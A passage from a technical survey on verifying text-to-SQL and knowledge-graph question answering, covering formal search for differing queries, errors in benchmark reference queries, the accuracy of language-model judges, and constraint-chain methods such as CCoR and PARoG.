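If no values satisfy the formulas, SpotIt tries two rows per table, and so on up to five. It needs the extra rows to catch the query that accepts any film by the director. In a table with one row, the prize and the date always belong to the same film, so the two queries agree. With two rows, the solver can give a director a winning film from 2008 and another film from 2020.

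SpotIt simplifies some SQL operations in its formulas, so it also runs both queries on the database it has found to check that their results differ. They did in 93 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the system under test. Raising the limit above three rows revealed few further differences.

The search covers joins, grouping, counts, nested queries and set operations. Klopfenstein and colleagues added support for many text and date operations, which raised the share of BIRD query pairs it could handle from about 85 to 95 per cent. On Spider 2.0, it could handle only 61 per cent of the pairs for one system and 51 for another. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which calculate values, such as a rank, across related rows. If SpotIt can't handle a pair or runs out of time, the model's query still passes.

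For ten systems on BIRD, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the search lowered the scores by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. Some of the differences between queries appear only in unrealistic databases. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds rules about realistic data, derived from BIRD's databases. A rule may limit a column to certain categories or require that one number never exceed another.

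Rules derived this way can be too strict. One BIRD question asks about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The reference query uses BETWEEN, which wrongly includes 8,000, while a model's query correctly excludes it. The lowest income in the database is 8,110, so a rule limiting incomes to the observed range would exclude 8,000, the only value on which the two queries differ. A language model therefore reviews the rules, discarding some and loosening others. This left 1,916 of the 6,264 rules.

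The table shows the five systems with the highest execution accuracy, with ranks among all ten in brackets.

| System | Execution accuracy | Search without rules | Search with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3% (1) | 60.1% (3) | 63.4% (2) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 60.9% (1) | 63.6% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 56.9% (6) | 60.6% (5) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 60.5% (2) | 63.2% (3) |
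| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.2% (5) | 59.9% (4) | 62.3% (4) |

With the rules, the ten scores were still 6.1 to 8.8 points below execution accuracy. The right rules depend on the user, and *ParSEval*, by Chen, Miao and colleagues, lets developers choose them. The tool generates test databases under adjustable assumptions, such as whether links between tables must hold or whether duplicates count, and shows a database on which the queries return different results.

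A lower score under these methods does not necessarily mean that a system wrote more wrong queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences they found for the 32B version of CSC-SQL. The model's query was wrong in 26 per cent of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10 per cent. In most of the others, the reference query was wrong.

One ambiguous question asks how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, were diagnosed with Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations and the model's query counts each patient once, but both return 2 on BIRD's data.

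The pattern was even clearer for 36 questions on which all ten systems passed the ordinary test but differed from the reference query under the search. The reference query was faulty for 31 of these questions, three questions were ambiguous, and only two involved real mistakes by the models.

### Errors in the reference queries

Jin and colleagues audited 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and the 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow with public reference queries. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model first ran test queries on the databases and reported possible errors. SQL experts then checked the reports and looked for similar errors in other questions.

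Some reference queries omit a constraint, just as model-written queries do. One Spider 2.0 question asks for utility patents, but its reference query includes patents of any type. BIRD's hints also contain errors, such as one that equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.

Jin and colleagues count an example as faulty if its question, hint or reference query has a problem, so an error rate above 50 per cent does not mean that half of the reference queries are wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that experts correcting BIRD Mini-Dev changed 26.5 per cent of the reference queries, 17.7 per cent of the questions and 19.4 per cent of the hints.

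The newest audit, in *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen questions from BIRD's development set. BIRD's team had published a revised version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

To estimate the rate for the whole set, Zhou and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, write a query for each question. Their system, SALUS, combines the models' disagreements with the reference query and other signs of error. It flagged 37.2 per cent of the questions in the revised version. In the sample checked by hand, it had caught 86 per cent of the faulty questions and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the sound ones. The estimated error rate e corrects for both kinds of mistake:

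e = (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 0.37

For another revision of BIRD, *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 questions in the development set. The table compares the audits.

| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 | 52.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | BIRD development set, random 200 | 34% |
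| Zhou and colleagues, estimate | BIRD development set, revised version | 37% (95% interval 30–43%) |
| Zhou and colleagues, estimate | Spider development set | 27% (95% interval 21–33%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set, 1,534 | 27% |

The error rates vary partly because auditors disagree on what counts as an error. An earlier audit of BIRD that Zhou and colleagues cite found errors in 6.9 per cent of questions, and another found them in 50.1 per cent.

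These errors can change which system looks best. Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. Execution accuracy for CHESS, a system from 2024, rose from 62 to 81 per cent, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Each question counts for one percentage point, so small differences in this ranking mean little, but a gain of 19 points is hard to attribute to chance.

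Much of the gain came from queries that were already correct. For 12 of the questions that CHESS newly passed, only the reference query had needed correction, and 11 of CHESS's original queries already matched the corrected version. In five of the 12 cases, the old reference query had counted duplicates because it lacked DISTINCT. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two passes on these questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotators. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) warns that models trained on faulty references may learn the errors, and recommends that benchmarks mark questions with several valid readings.

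Zhou and colleagues calculate how large a lead must be to survive the errors. Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/N, where N is the number of questions. If all 564 questions estimated to be faulty caused changes of this size, independently and in either direction, the standard deviation of the gap would be:

2√564 / 1,534 ≈ 3.10 percentage points

A lead would then have to exceed 1.645 times this figure, or 5.09 points, to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. On BIRD's development set, the top system's lead over each of the next 20 is too small to meet this standard. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the largest possible changes, but it also assumes that corrections favour neither system on average. A system like CHESS, which gains from many corrections of the same kind, could overcome a larger gap.

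### Wrong answers in graph benchmarks

Scores on graph benchmarks usually depend on stored answers instead. Zhang and colleagues checked over 1,000 questions from 16 datasets. They judged 57 per cent of the sampled answers correct on average across the datasets, but only about half in WebQSP and CWQ. The WebQSP sample was small, so sampling error alone could shift its figure by about ten percentage points either way.

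Some questions have no single correct answer to store. WebQSP includes the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?", but several athletes and at least two fictional characters have that name. In other cases, the stored answer is right but too narrow. The stored answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so a strict comparison rejects "Australian dollar".

FreebaseQA did far better in the audit, with 98.67 per cent of the sampled answers correct. But its questions are easy, and GPT-4o answered about 90 per cent of them without a graph. A dataset can therefore have reliable answers and still be a poor test of whether a system plans correctly.

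Apart from problems with stored answers, the graph that comes with a benchmark may lack the facts needed to check a constraint. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) points out that the graphs commonly paired with RoG's questions contain no dates, numbers or other literal values. A check that relies on these graphs therefore cannot test the relevant constraints in 10.3 per cent of WebQSP questions and 28.6 per cent of CWQ questions. The missing values explained a minority of the wrong answers that passed such a check (46 of 158 on WebQSP and 63 of 200 on CWQ).

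A reference path can also leave out part of the question. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) reports cases in PathQuestion, another graph dataset, where the question specifies a gender but the relation in the reference path does not. These cases were found with a model's help, and nobody checked the whole dataset, so they do not give an error rate.

Test suites and formal search can catch many mistakes that execution accuracy misses, provided the reference query is correct. If it is wrong, a stricter comparison is more likely to reject correct queries. A database on which two queries return different results can help a person decide which query matches the question's intended meaning, but the database alone can't determine that. When a user asks a new question, there is no reference query to compare with.

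## Asking a language model whether the plan fits the question

A system without a reference query can ask a language model whether the plan matches the question. Running the plan is rarely enough to tell. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 wrong queries that one system, CodeS, had written for BIRD, and all but nine were valid SQL that did not match the question. The checking model, usually called a judge, has a harder task than the equivalence judges described earlier because it must first work out what the question requires.

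### Extracting constraints and checking each path

*Deliberation on Priors* builds such a check into a system for knowledge graphs. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B proposes several relation paths, and a general model such as GPT-4.1 works through them:

1. The model lists the question's constraints, using descriptions of the five types given earlier. For "What country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen?", it should write that the answer is a country, that it borders France and that it contains the airport.
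2. It picks the path that looks most relevant, without using the list.
3. The system follows this path in the graph and retrieves the facts.
4. The model ranks the possible answers and judges whether the facts satisfy the constraints.
5. If they don't, it explains what is missing, and the explanation goes into the prompt for choosing another path.

One of the paper's examples is "Mary is a notable figure in which religion that is observed in Indonesia?" The first path led from Indonesia to Islam, Protestantism and Catholicism. The judge rejected it because nothing connected these religions to Mary. The second path led from Mary to Judaism and Catholicism. The system kept both sets of facts, and the model chose Catholicism, which appeared in both. Neither path covered the whole question, so the answer depended on the model comparing the two lists correctly.

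The table shows how often the top answer was correct with GPT-4.1 (2025), on 500 questions from each dataset.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| Model decides for itself what counts as a constraint | 83.4% | 74.4% |
| Judge doesn't report the violated constraint | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| No check | 82.0% | 70.8% |

The check raises scores by about five points, or roughly 25 questions per dataset. On WebQSP, most of the gain disappears if the judge gives only a verdict, so the explanation seems to matter more there than the rejection. However, the scores measure only the answers, not whether the paths match the question.

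Second attempts were probably uncommon. A single pass through several candidate paths takes three model calls, and with GPT-3.5 the system averaged 2.5 calls per question on WebQSP and 2.9 on CWQ.

The judge can only check the constraints on its list. The extraction step had an F1 score of 90.2 on 100 WebQSP questions and 92.9 on 100 CWQ questions, so the lists were good but not complete. In one of the worked examples in the judge's own prompt, the question is about Justin Bieber's brother, but the list of constraints is empty, and the sample answer is to approve a path that leads to all his siblings.

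The extraction step can also misstate a constraint. One question asks which Super Bowl was won by the team that won the AFC Championship Game in 2013. That team, the Baltimore Ravens, has won two Super Bowls, and the benchmark accepts both. The extracted constraint was that the team won both competitions in 2013, which seems to apply the date to the Super Bowl as well. The judge then rejected the earlier of the two correct answers.

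The loop stops when the judge accepts a path or when only one candidate is left, so the system can end up using a path that failed the check. This happened with a question about the currency used before the euro in the place where Louis-Eugène Cavaignac, a French general, was appointed to a government position. The only candidate path went from his nationality to the currencies that France uses now, the euro and the CFP franc. The judge correctly rejected both, but the system had no other path to try and returned them anyway. The correct path, according to the paper, leads to France's former currencies. It also starts from his nationality, although the question is about the place where he was appointed.

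### A judge that only looks for an answer

*Self-Reflective Planning with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with a different test. The system shows the model four solved questions similar to the new one, has it write a path, and retrieves the facts. The model then chooses "have answer" or "no answer". If it chooses "no answer", it keeps the useful part of the path and edits the rest.

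For a question about Carmen Electra's films, the first path went from the actress to her roles and then to the actor in each role, which led back to Carmen Electra. The judge found no answer, and the model changed the last relation so that the path led to films. This kind of mistake is easy to notice because the result contains no films.

The paper's opening example is harder: "Where was the author of 'Profiles in Courage' raised?" A path from the book to John F. Kennedy, then to the places he lived, returns Washington, D.C. Zhu and colleagues call this wrong because living somewhere is different from being raised there. The path they consider correct uses his place of birth and returns Brookline. But this path doesn't match the question either, because it assumes Kennedy stayed in Brookline, and people often grow up somewhere other than where they were born.

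The judge's test would not reliably catch either mistake, since both paths return a place that could be an answer. In the film example, the path awarded_to → directed_by returns Lima along with two wrong directors. The judge could reasonably return "have answer", and the loop would stop without checking the date or the nationality.

With GPT-4.1-mini (2025), the system's top answer was correct for 83.6 per cent of WebQSP questions, 69.0 per cent of CWQ questions and 78.8 per cent of 1,000 GrailQA questions. Readi, an earlier system that also edits its paths, scored 80.9, 60.2 and 71.7 per cent with the same model. The two systems differ in several ways, including the solved examples, so the judge may account for only part of the gain.

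### Finding and repairing errors in SQL

The judge prompt in *PV-SQL* (2026) resembles the one in *Deliberation on Priors*. It contains the SQL, the constraints extracted from the question, and a checklist that includes whether the query applies every filter. It also includes an instruction to avoid false positives, which matters because a system that tries to repair a correct query will usually break it.

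*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model's judgement with evidence from the database. The system collects 14 warning signs. Nine come from the database, such as a condition that matches no rows, an abnormal result or a join through an unnecessary table. The other five come from a language model, which checks for problems such as ambiguous columns and ignored hints, and gives a general verdict on the query. Each sign is unreliable by itself, so SQLens uses how the signs agree and disagree to estimate how far to trust each one, without knowing which queries are correct. It then trains a classifier on the result.

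One of their examples asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The correct answer is 26, but the query returned 0. It had the branch name in the wrong form and looked for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". A result of 0 is suspicious, so a check might well catch these errors. Fixing them would give 23, which looks normal but is still wrong because the query also joins two tables on unrelated columns.

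SQLens repairs a query by having the model fix the most serious problem first and then checking the query again. At the end, the model compares the original query with the revised one and keeps the better version. The table gives the results on BIRD for queries from four systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) wrote all the queries and was also the judge.

| Source of the queries | Wrong queries caught by a yes/no question | Wrong queries caught by SQLens | SQLens warnings that were right | Queries fixed | Queries broken |
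|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 49% | 58% | 66 | 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 43% | 76% | 82% | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 8% | 45% | 63% | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 16% | 45% | 53% | 40 | 12 |

SQLens did best on DIN-SQL because so many of that system's mistakes showed up when the queries ran. Abnormal results alone identified 37 per cent of DIN-SQL's wrong queries, with hardly any false alarms, but only 7 per cent of MAC-SQL's. On CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems, nearly half of the warnings were false, and the repairs raised accuracy only from 67.9 to 69.7 per cent. Asking the model to review its own work was worse still. When the queries came from the plain prompt, this fixed 22 of them and broke 21.

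False alarms do more damage as the original system improves, because there are more correct queries to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. *ErrorLLM* (2026) reports that a general self-correction prompt lowered the BIRD score of OpenSearch-SQL, a strong system, from 71.4 to 61.3 per cent. Two dedicated repair methods also lowered it. ErrorLLM first checks the query with a small model trained to recognise 12 types of error, and leaves the query alone if the model finds none. This method raised the score from 71.4 to 72.3 per cent.

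### Scoring queries in production

Companies also want to know how well a system works after launch, when no reference queries exist for what users ask. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) proposes a judge called STEF for this purpose. It reads the user's question, the system's expanded version of it, the SQL and a set of local rules. It doesn't run the query or see the database's structure.

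STEF lists the conditions in the question and the filters in the SQL, compares the two lists, and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. Apart from a one-point allowance for harmless extra filters, the score out of 100 is:

score = (F + V) / 10 × 100 × C

F is 5 if the query's filters match those the question requires, 4 if the query adds extra filters, 3 if it has only some of the required filters, and 0 if it has none of them. V runs from 0 for "Incorrect" to 5 for "Correct". C is 1 if the judge's confidence is high, and 0.8 or 0.5 if it is lower.

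Suppose the film query leaves out the date, so F is 3. If the judge still confidently labels the query "Correct", the score is 80, which STEF classes as "Good" and suitable for low-priority review. A verdict of "Potentially Incorrect" would lower the score to 50. The omission therefore affects the score, but a mistaken verdict can offset most of that effect.

The judge also has to assume that every column in the query exists. Without the database's structure, it is unlikely to detect that a query uses a column for nominations when the question asks about awards. The system under test also produces the expanded question. If it interprets "Portuguese" as "born in Portugal" and writes this into the expanded question, the judge may treat that interpretation as part of the question. STEF checks the quality of the expanded question, but this check also relies on a model's interpretation.

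Arif and Singh report average scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three production systems. These are the judge's own scores, so they don't measure how often it was right. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares model judges with human experts in a deployment at Amazon. Where the experts clearly preferred one system's output, the judges agreed with them 83 per cent of the time, but the better of two queries may still omit a condition from the question.

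### How often judges are wrong

Measuring the errors directly requires queries already known to be correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,019 correct and 999 incorrect queries that three systems wrote for BIRD questions, after first removing faulty reference queries, and marked the type of each error. The six models they tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, judged the queries correctly 75 per cent of the time on average. Most were too ready to reject queries, catching over 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also rejecting about a third of the right ones, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards accepting them.

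The models were worse at identifying what was wrong. When a query lacked a condition stated in the question, they identified this error in 36 to 71 per cent of cases. When the question only implied the condition, such as leaving out students who have no grade yet, they did so in 0 to 14 per cent. *DataTrace* (2026) points out that the models had to judge from the text alone, without running anything.

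The labels can also be misleading because they are based on execution accuracy. If a query omits a condition without changing the result, a judge that flags the omission is counted as raising a false alarm. In other studies, some false alarms come from errors in the reference queries. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, four judges reviewed 106 of BIRD's reference queries about a bank. They objected to 65, and people confirmed 27 of these as real errors. For example, one query returned the youngest client when the question asked for the oldest.

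That audit focuses on GPT-4o-mini, the judge mentioned earlier that made up constraints. On a set of questions about telecom customers, it rejected 77 per cent of the correct queries in a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. Most of the wrongly rejected queries were flagged because the judge treated only grades A to D as valid, and the preview of the results contained other values, such as "E" and "z", that it said the query should have excluded.

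Removing the preview cut false alarms to 7 per cent, but the judge then accepted 60 per cent of the wrong queries, up from 14 per cent. Three other changes to the prompt had a similar effect. Changing the model worked better. On 200 random questions, where about nine in ten queries were correct, the open model Qwen3.6-27B matched the human verdict 98 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well, but both were noticeably less reliable on the disputed cases.

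The most recent test uses a stronger judge on harder questions. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers to 755 questions about solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers, in one version by querying a database of 45,441 device records. Checked against calculated values, 52.6 per cent of the database answers were right.

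Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6 per cent of the wrong database answers when it had only the question and the answer, and 26.0 per cent when it also had the queries and their results. With the queries, it detected, for instance, that one calculated a mean instead of a median and that another had a filter loose enough to mix two materials. It accepted only 0.8 per cent when it had the correct answer.

The judge was still unreliable on individual answers when it could see the queries, since it also rejected 24.2 per cent of the right ones. These rejections almost cancelled out the wrong answers it accepted, so its estimate of the system's accuracy, 52.2 per cent, was very close to the true figure. A company looking only at the average would have had no reason to doubt the judge.

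The last column of the next table applies the ratio from the discussion of successful runs to a judge's approval. In the first two rows, the figures for correct queries that were rejected are calculated from other published results.

| Judge | What it judged | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Its own queries for BIRD (*ErrorLLM*) | 71% | 25% | 1.1 |
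| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its own queries, written with MAC-SQL | 92% | 3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | Queries in *NL2SQL-BUGs* | 15% | 32% | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Queries in *NL2SQL-BUGs* | 14% | 33% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Telecom queries, many disputed | 14% | 77% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Telecom queries, many disputed | 36% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Solar cell answers, with queries and results | 26% | 24% | 2.9 |

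Of the solar cell answers, 53 per cent are right. The share is 76 per cent among the answers Opus 5.5 approves and about 27 per cent among those it rejects.

### Whether the judge repeats the planner's mistake

In all these checks, the judge may misread the question in the same way as the planner. If a model takes "after 2010" to include 2010 when it writes the query, it may well do so again when it checks the query. Training methods that compare the question with a reconstruction of it have the same weakness.

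The first four rows of the table fit this objection. Both models caught most of the wrong queries in the benchmark but few of their own. GPT-4o's self-check was close to useless, because it objected to 29 per cent of its wrong queries and 25 per cent of its right ones. However, the benchmark and self-check results aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differed and some of the benchmark's queries came from older systems whose mistakes may be easier to see. Other benchmark queries came from CHESS running on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was partly judging its own work there too.

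*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tests the objection more directly. GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for 800 BIRD questions, and several judges scored the queries without running them. The measure is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct query higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
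| The model writes the same query repeatedly | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

GPT-4o-mini was the worst judge of its own queries, but it is also the weakest of the three models. Claude, which comes from a different company, did barely better than GPT-4o. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it belongs to the same model family as the query writer. Combining the two stronger judges helped because they often gave different scores to the same query.

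Asking the model that wrote the queries to correct them was much less useful. After one round of revision, GPT-4o-mini's confidence was at least 90 per cent for nearly all of its queries, although fewer than half were correct.

In the solar cell study, Qwen3-14B also judged its own answers. Shown the queries and results, it accepted 26.8 per cent of the wrong database answers, almost the same share as Opus 5.5. But it was a worse judge than Opus 5.5, because it rejected more of the right answers across all six versions of the question-answering system. Even Opus 5.5, which comes from another company, accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, which suggests that many of the errors are hard to see, whichever model wrote the query.

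Different models can also make the same mistake. A telecom query in the audit reached the judge only if at least two of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had produced queries with the same result. Some of these queries were still wrong, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 36 per cent of the wrong ones in the disputed sample. The audit's remedy is to use three strong judges and send a query to a person whenever the judges disagree, which happened in about 10 per cent of cases. Agreement with the human verdicts improved on the remaining queries, but this procedure can't catch a mistake that all three judges make.

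*VeriPIE* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. It asks a model several times to list the features the answer should have, and keeps only those that more than half of the attempts include. The paper notes that "Agreement does not prove correctness" and adds some fixed, handwritten rules. One rule covers questions that supply a formula dividing a total by the number of all rows. It flags any query that instead uses SQL's average function, which ignores rows with missing values, no matter how many of the model's attempts made the same substitution.

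## Running the question's constraints as queries

A model that checks a condition from memory can get the facts wrong even if it reads the question correctly. Liu and colleagues, who built CCoR, give the example of a question that asks for American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. A model that recalls Tom Hooper as American would keep him in the answer. He is British, so a query for each director's nationality would drop him if the graph has his nationality right. Several systems from 2026 therefore include the constraints in what they execute.

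### Two chains and their intersection

Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR, August 2026) builds two relation paths, or chains. The main chain finds candidates and the constraint chain finds which of them meet a condition. The system works as follows:

1. Starting from an entity in the question, a program looks up the relations that could extend the main chain, and the model keeps the three most relevant. The model then extends the chain, goes back to an earlier alternative, stops, or turns to a constraint.
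2. If the candidates are the right kind of thing but a condition remains, the model rewrites the condition as a separate question, such as "Among all directors, who is from America?" It also picks the point on the main chain where the condition applies.
3. The model builds the constraint chain by the same search. Here the chain is the nationality relation, and the model chooses America as the value it must reach.
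4. The program combines both chains into one SPARQL query and runs it.

The answer is the intersection of the candidates and the entities that meet the condition:

E_final = E_cand ∩ E_con

If the model sees no remaining condition, all the candidates become the answer.

The choice in step 2 can change the result. For instance, if the model attaches a film's release year to the director instead of the film, the query accepts any of the director's films, as in the earlier example of a misplaced constraint.

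Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The main chain leads from Robinson to eight teams. The constraint chain follows the fight_song relation from each team to its song and leaves only Washington Huskies football, the benchmark's answer. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph (PoG), a 2024 system that divides a question into sub-goals, both fell back on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington". They needed 32 and 30 model calls respectively, while CCoR needed six.

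The song belongs to the whole university, and Robinson also played basketball there. The query returns only teams that the graph links to the song, so a missing fact could remove a correct answer.

CCoR doesn't always run the constraint as a query. If it can't build a constraint chain, the model filters the candidates from memory, and if the main chain fails too, the model answers the whole question from memory. Liu and colleagues expect the first fallback to handle conditions that are hard to write as a chain, such as some dates and comparisons, so the model could end up checking the condition "after 2010" from memory.

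*SCoP* (2026) covers this gap for questions about time. A model turns each time condition into a fixed form that includes the comparison, the reference date or event, and the level of detail, such as day or year. The system filters the facts by these conditions, then ranks them to handle words like "first" and "last". This order works for "the first president after 2000", but some questions require ranking before filtering.

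### How much the constraint chain adds

CCoR's predecessor, CoR, always left constraints to the model's memory, a limitation listed in *Chain-of-Relations* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026). Removing the constraint chain from CCoR turns it back into CoR. The table shows results on CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini (2025), with one more component removed in each row.

| Version | At least one correct answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
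| Full CCoR | 67.0% | 57.8 |
| No constraint chain, so the model filters from memory | 60.3% | 52.0 |
| Also no return to earlier alternatives | 57.2% | 50.0 |
| Also no filtering by the model | 48.2% | 42.8 |

Running the constraints as queries raises F1 by 5.8 points over having the model filter from memory. Removing the model's filter lowers F1 by another 7.2 points, so the model's memory is often good enough for the constraints in CWQ. It might not be good enough for a company's private data.

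Liu and colleagues also tested 500 CWQ questions that carry a constraint. With GPT-4.1-mini, CCoR found a correct answer for 68.4 per cent of them and PoG for 54.2 per cent. This measure doesn't penalise extra wrong answers, so F1 better shows whether the constraints took effect. CCoR's F1 was 62.3 and PoG's was 51.6.

The constraint chain can't be the only reason for this lead. On CWQ as a whole, where about a third of the questions have no constraint, CCoR's lead in F1 was larger, 15.6 points instead of 10.7. Sampling may explain some of the difference, but CCoR also searches differently. PoG keeps only a few entities at each step. In the Oscar example, a search that keeps three of the 97 winning actors loses every director who worked only with the other 94. CCoR follows a relation from all 97 actors at once.

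With GPT-3.5, CCoR beat PoG's published score by 2.8 points on CWQ and by 3.1 on WebQSP, where constraints are much rarer. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that CCoR helps most when constraints are common. The ablation is better evidence for the constraint chain because it changes one component at a time.

### Scoring where an answer came from

Liu and colleagues measure the source of the answers with the Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR). An answer gets a weight w of 1 if it comes entirely from running queries on the graph, 0.5 if the model filters candidates from the graph, and 0 if the model answers from memory. KGR is the average weight over N questions:

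KGR = (1/N) Σ w(aᵢ)

GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP without any graph, even though its KGR was 0. With CCoR, the same model had an F1 of 78.0 and a KGR of 90.4 per cent.

But neither KGR nor GCR's faithful reasoning ratio tests whether the queries match the question. For a shorter version of the film question, "Which Portuguese directors made a film that won the Dove Prize?", the correct answer is Costa and Lima.

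| What the system does | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the nationality as a constraint chain | Costa, Lima | 1 |
| Overlooks the nationality and stops | Costa, Lima, Weber | 1 |
| Fails to build the constraint chain, and the model filters correctly | Costa, Lima | 0.5 |
| Answers correctly from memory | Costa, Lima | 0 |

A constraint chain that uses place of birth instead of nationality would also get the full weight if it runs. A system could therefore raise its KGR by leaving out constraints that are hard for it to handle.

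A single average also does not show the mix of sources. On the 500 constrained questions, CCoR's KGR was 61.9 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini. Between 24 and 62 per cent of the answers could have come entirely from the graph, depending on how many got half weight.

For CoR, it is possible to work out the mix. The earlier paper used a yes/no version of the rate, which gave full credit even if the model filtered the candidates. CoR scored 77.0 per cent on CWQ by that version and 49.8 by the weighted one. The accuracy figures in the two papers are the same, so both rates probably describe the same runs. If x is the share of answers entirely from the graph and y the share that the model filtered, then:

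x + y = 77.0 and x + y/2 = 49.8, so y = 54.4 and x = 22.6

The model's memory thus contributed to more than half of the answers counted as grounded under the older definition. The rates for Think-on-Graph and PoG did not change between the two papers despite the new definition, so the comparison may not use the same definition for all the systems.

Liu and colleagues combine KGR with accuracy in a score called Faithful-F1:

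Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

Faithful-F1 multiplies the average KGR by the average F1, so it can't show whether the correct answers are the ones from the graph. Suppose two systems each answer half the questions from the graph and half from memory. The first gets all its graph answers right and all its memory answers wrong, and the second does the reverse. Both have a KGR and an F1 of 50 per cent, and so a Faithful-F1 of 25 per cent. Multiplying the two values for each question before averaging would give 50 per cent for the first system and 0 for the second.

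A stronger model raised KGR much more than accuracy. With GPT-5.4-mini (2026), KGR on the constrained questions rose from 61.9 to 77.3 per cent, while F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1. Faithful-F1 rose by almost 12 points, mostly because more queries ran to completion.

### Plans learned from SPARQL

PARoG, a system presented at ICLR 2026, is designed to include the question's constraints in the plan from the start. In *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) begin with benchmark questions and their reference SPARQL queries. GPT-4o breaks each query into plain-language steps and writes a new question from them. The researchers then train a Llama 3.1 8B model on 74,802 of these examples to write the steps for a question. The steps can include conjunctions, comparisons and superlatives.

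The earlier question was about the country that borders France and has an airport serving Nijmegen. A system that follows a single chain of steps first lists France's neighbours and keeps a few, so it may drop Germany before it looks at any airports. PARoG's plan finds the countries that border France, separately finds the countries with an airport serving Nijmegen, and keeps those on both lists.

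With GPT-4 as the answering model, PARoG answered 79.3 per cent of CWQ questions correctly, against 75.0 per cent for PoG. The choice of planner had a large effect. With GPT-3.5 as the answering model, PARoG scored 73.3 per cent with the trained 8B planner, 68.7 per cent with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 as planner, and 65.2 per cent with GPT-3.5 as planner. Questions with superlatives remained difficult. PARoG answered 44.6 per cent of them correctly, and PoG 37 per cent.

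GPT-4o writes the training questions to fit the steps, so they may be easier to plan for than questions from real users.

PARoG also doesn't run its plan as one query. For each step, the model first answers from memory, then searches the graph and revises its answer. If it judges the retrieved facts irrelevant, it keeps the answer from memory. When asked which Adam Sandler film is about Christmas, the system retrieved his films. The plan included the Christmas constraint, but the system found nothing about Christmas in the graph, so the model chose *Eight Crazy Nights* from memory. The benchmark counts this answer as correct, although the film is mainly about Hanukkah.

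In another case, the question was which film Ron Howard "did" with the cinematographer Mark Irwin. PARoG found *Scream* among Irwin's films and *Apollo 13* among those Howard directed, and answered *Scream*. Intersecting the two results would have returned no films. The correct answer is *Osmosis Jones*, in which Howard acted.

### Poor search or a mismatched plan

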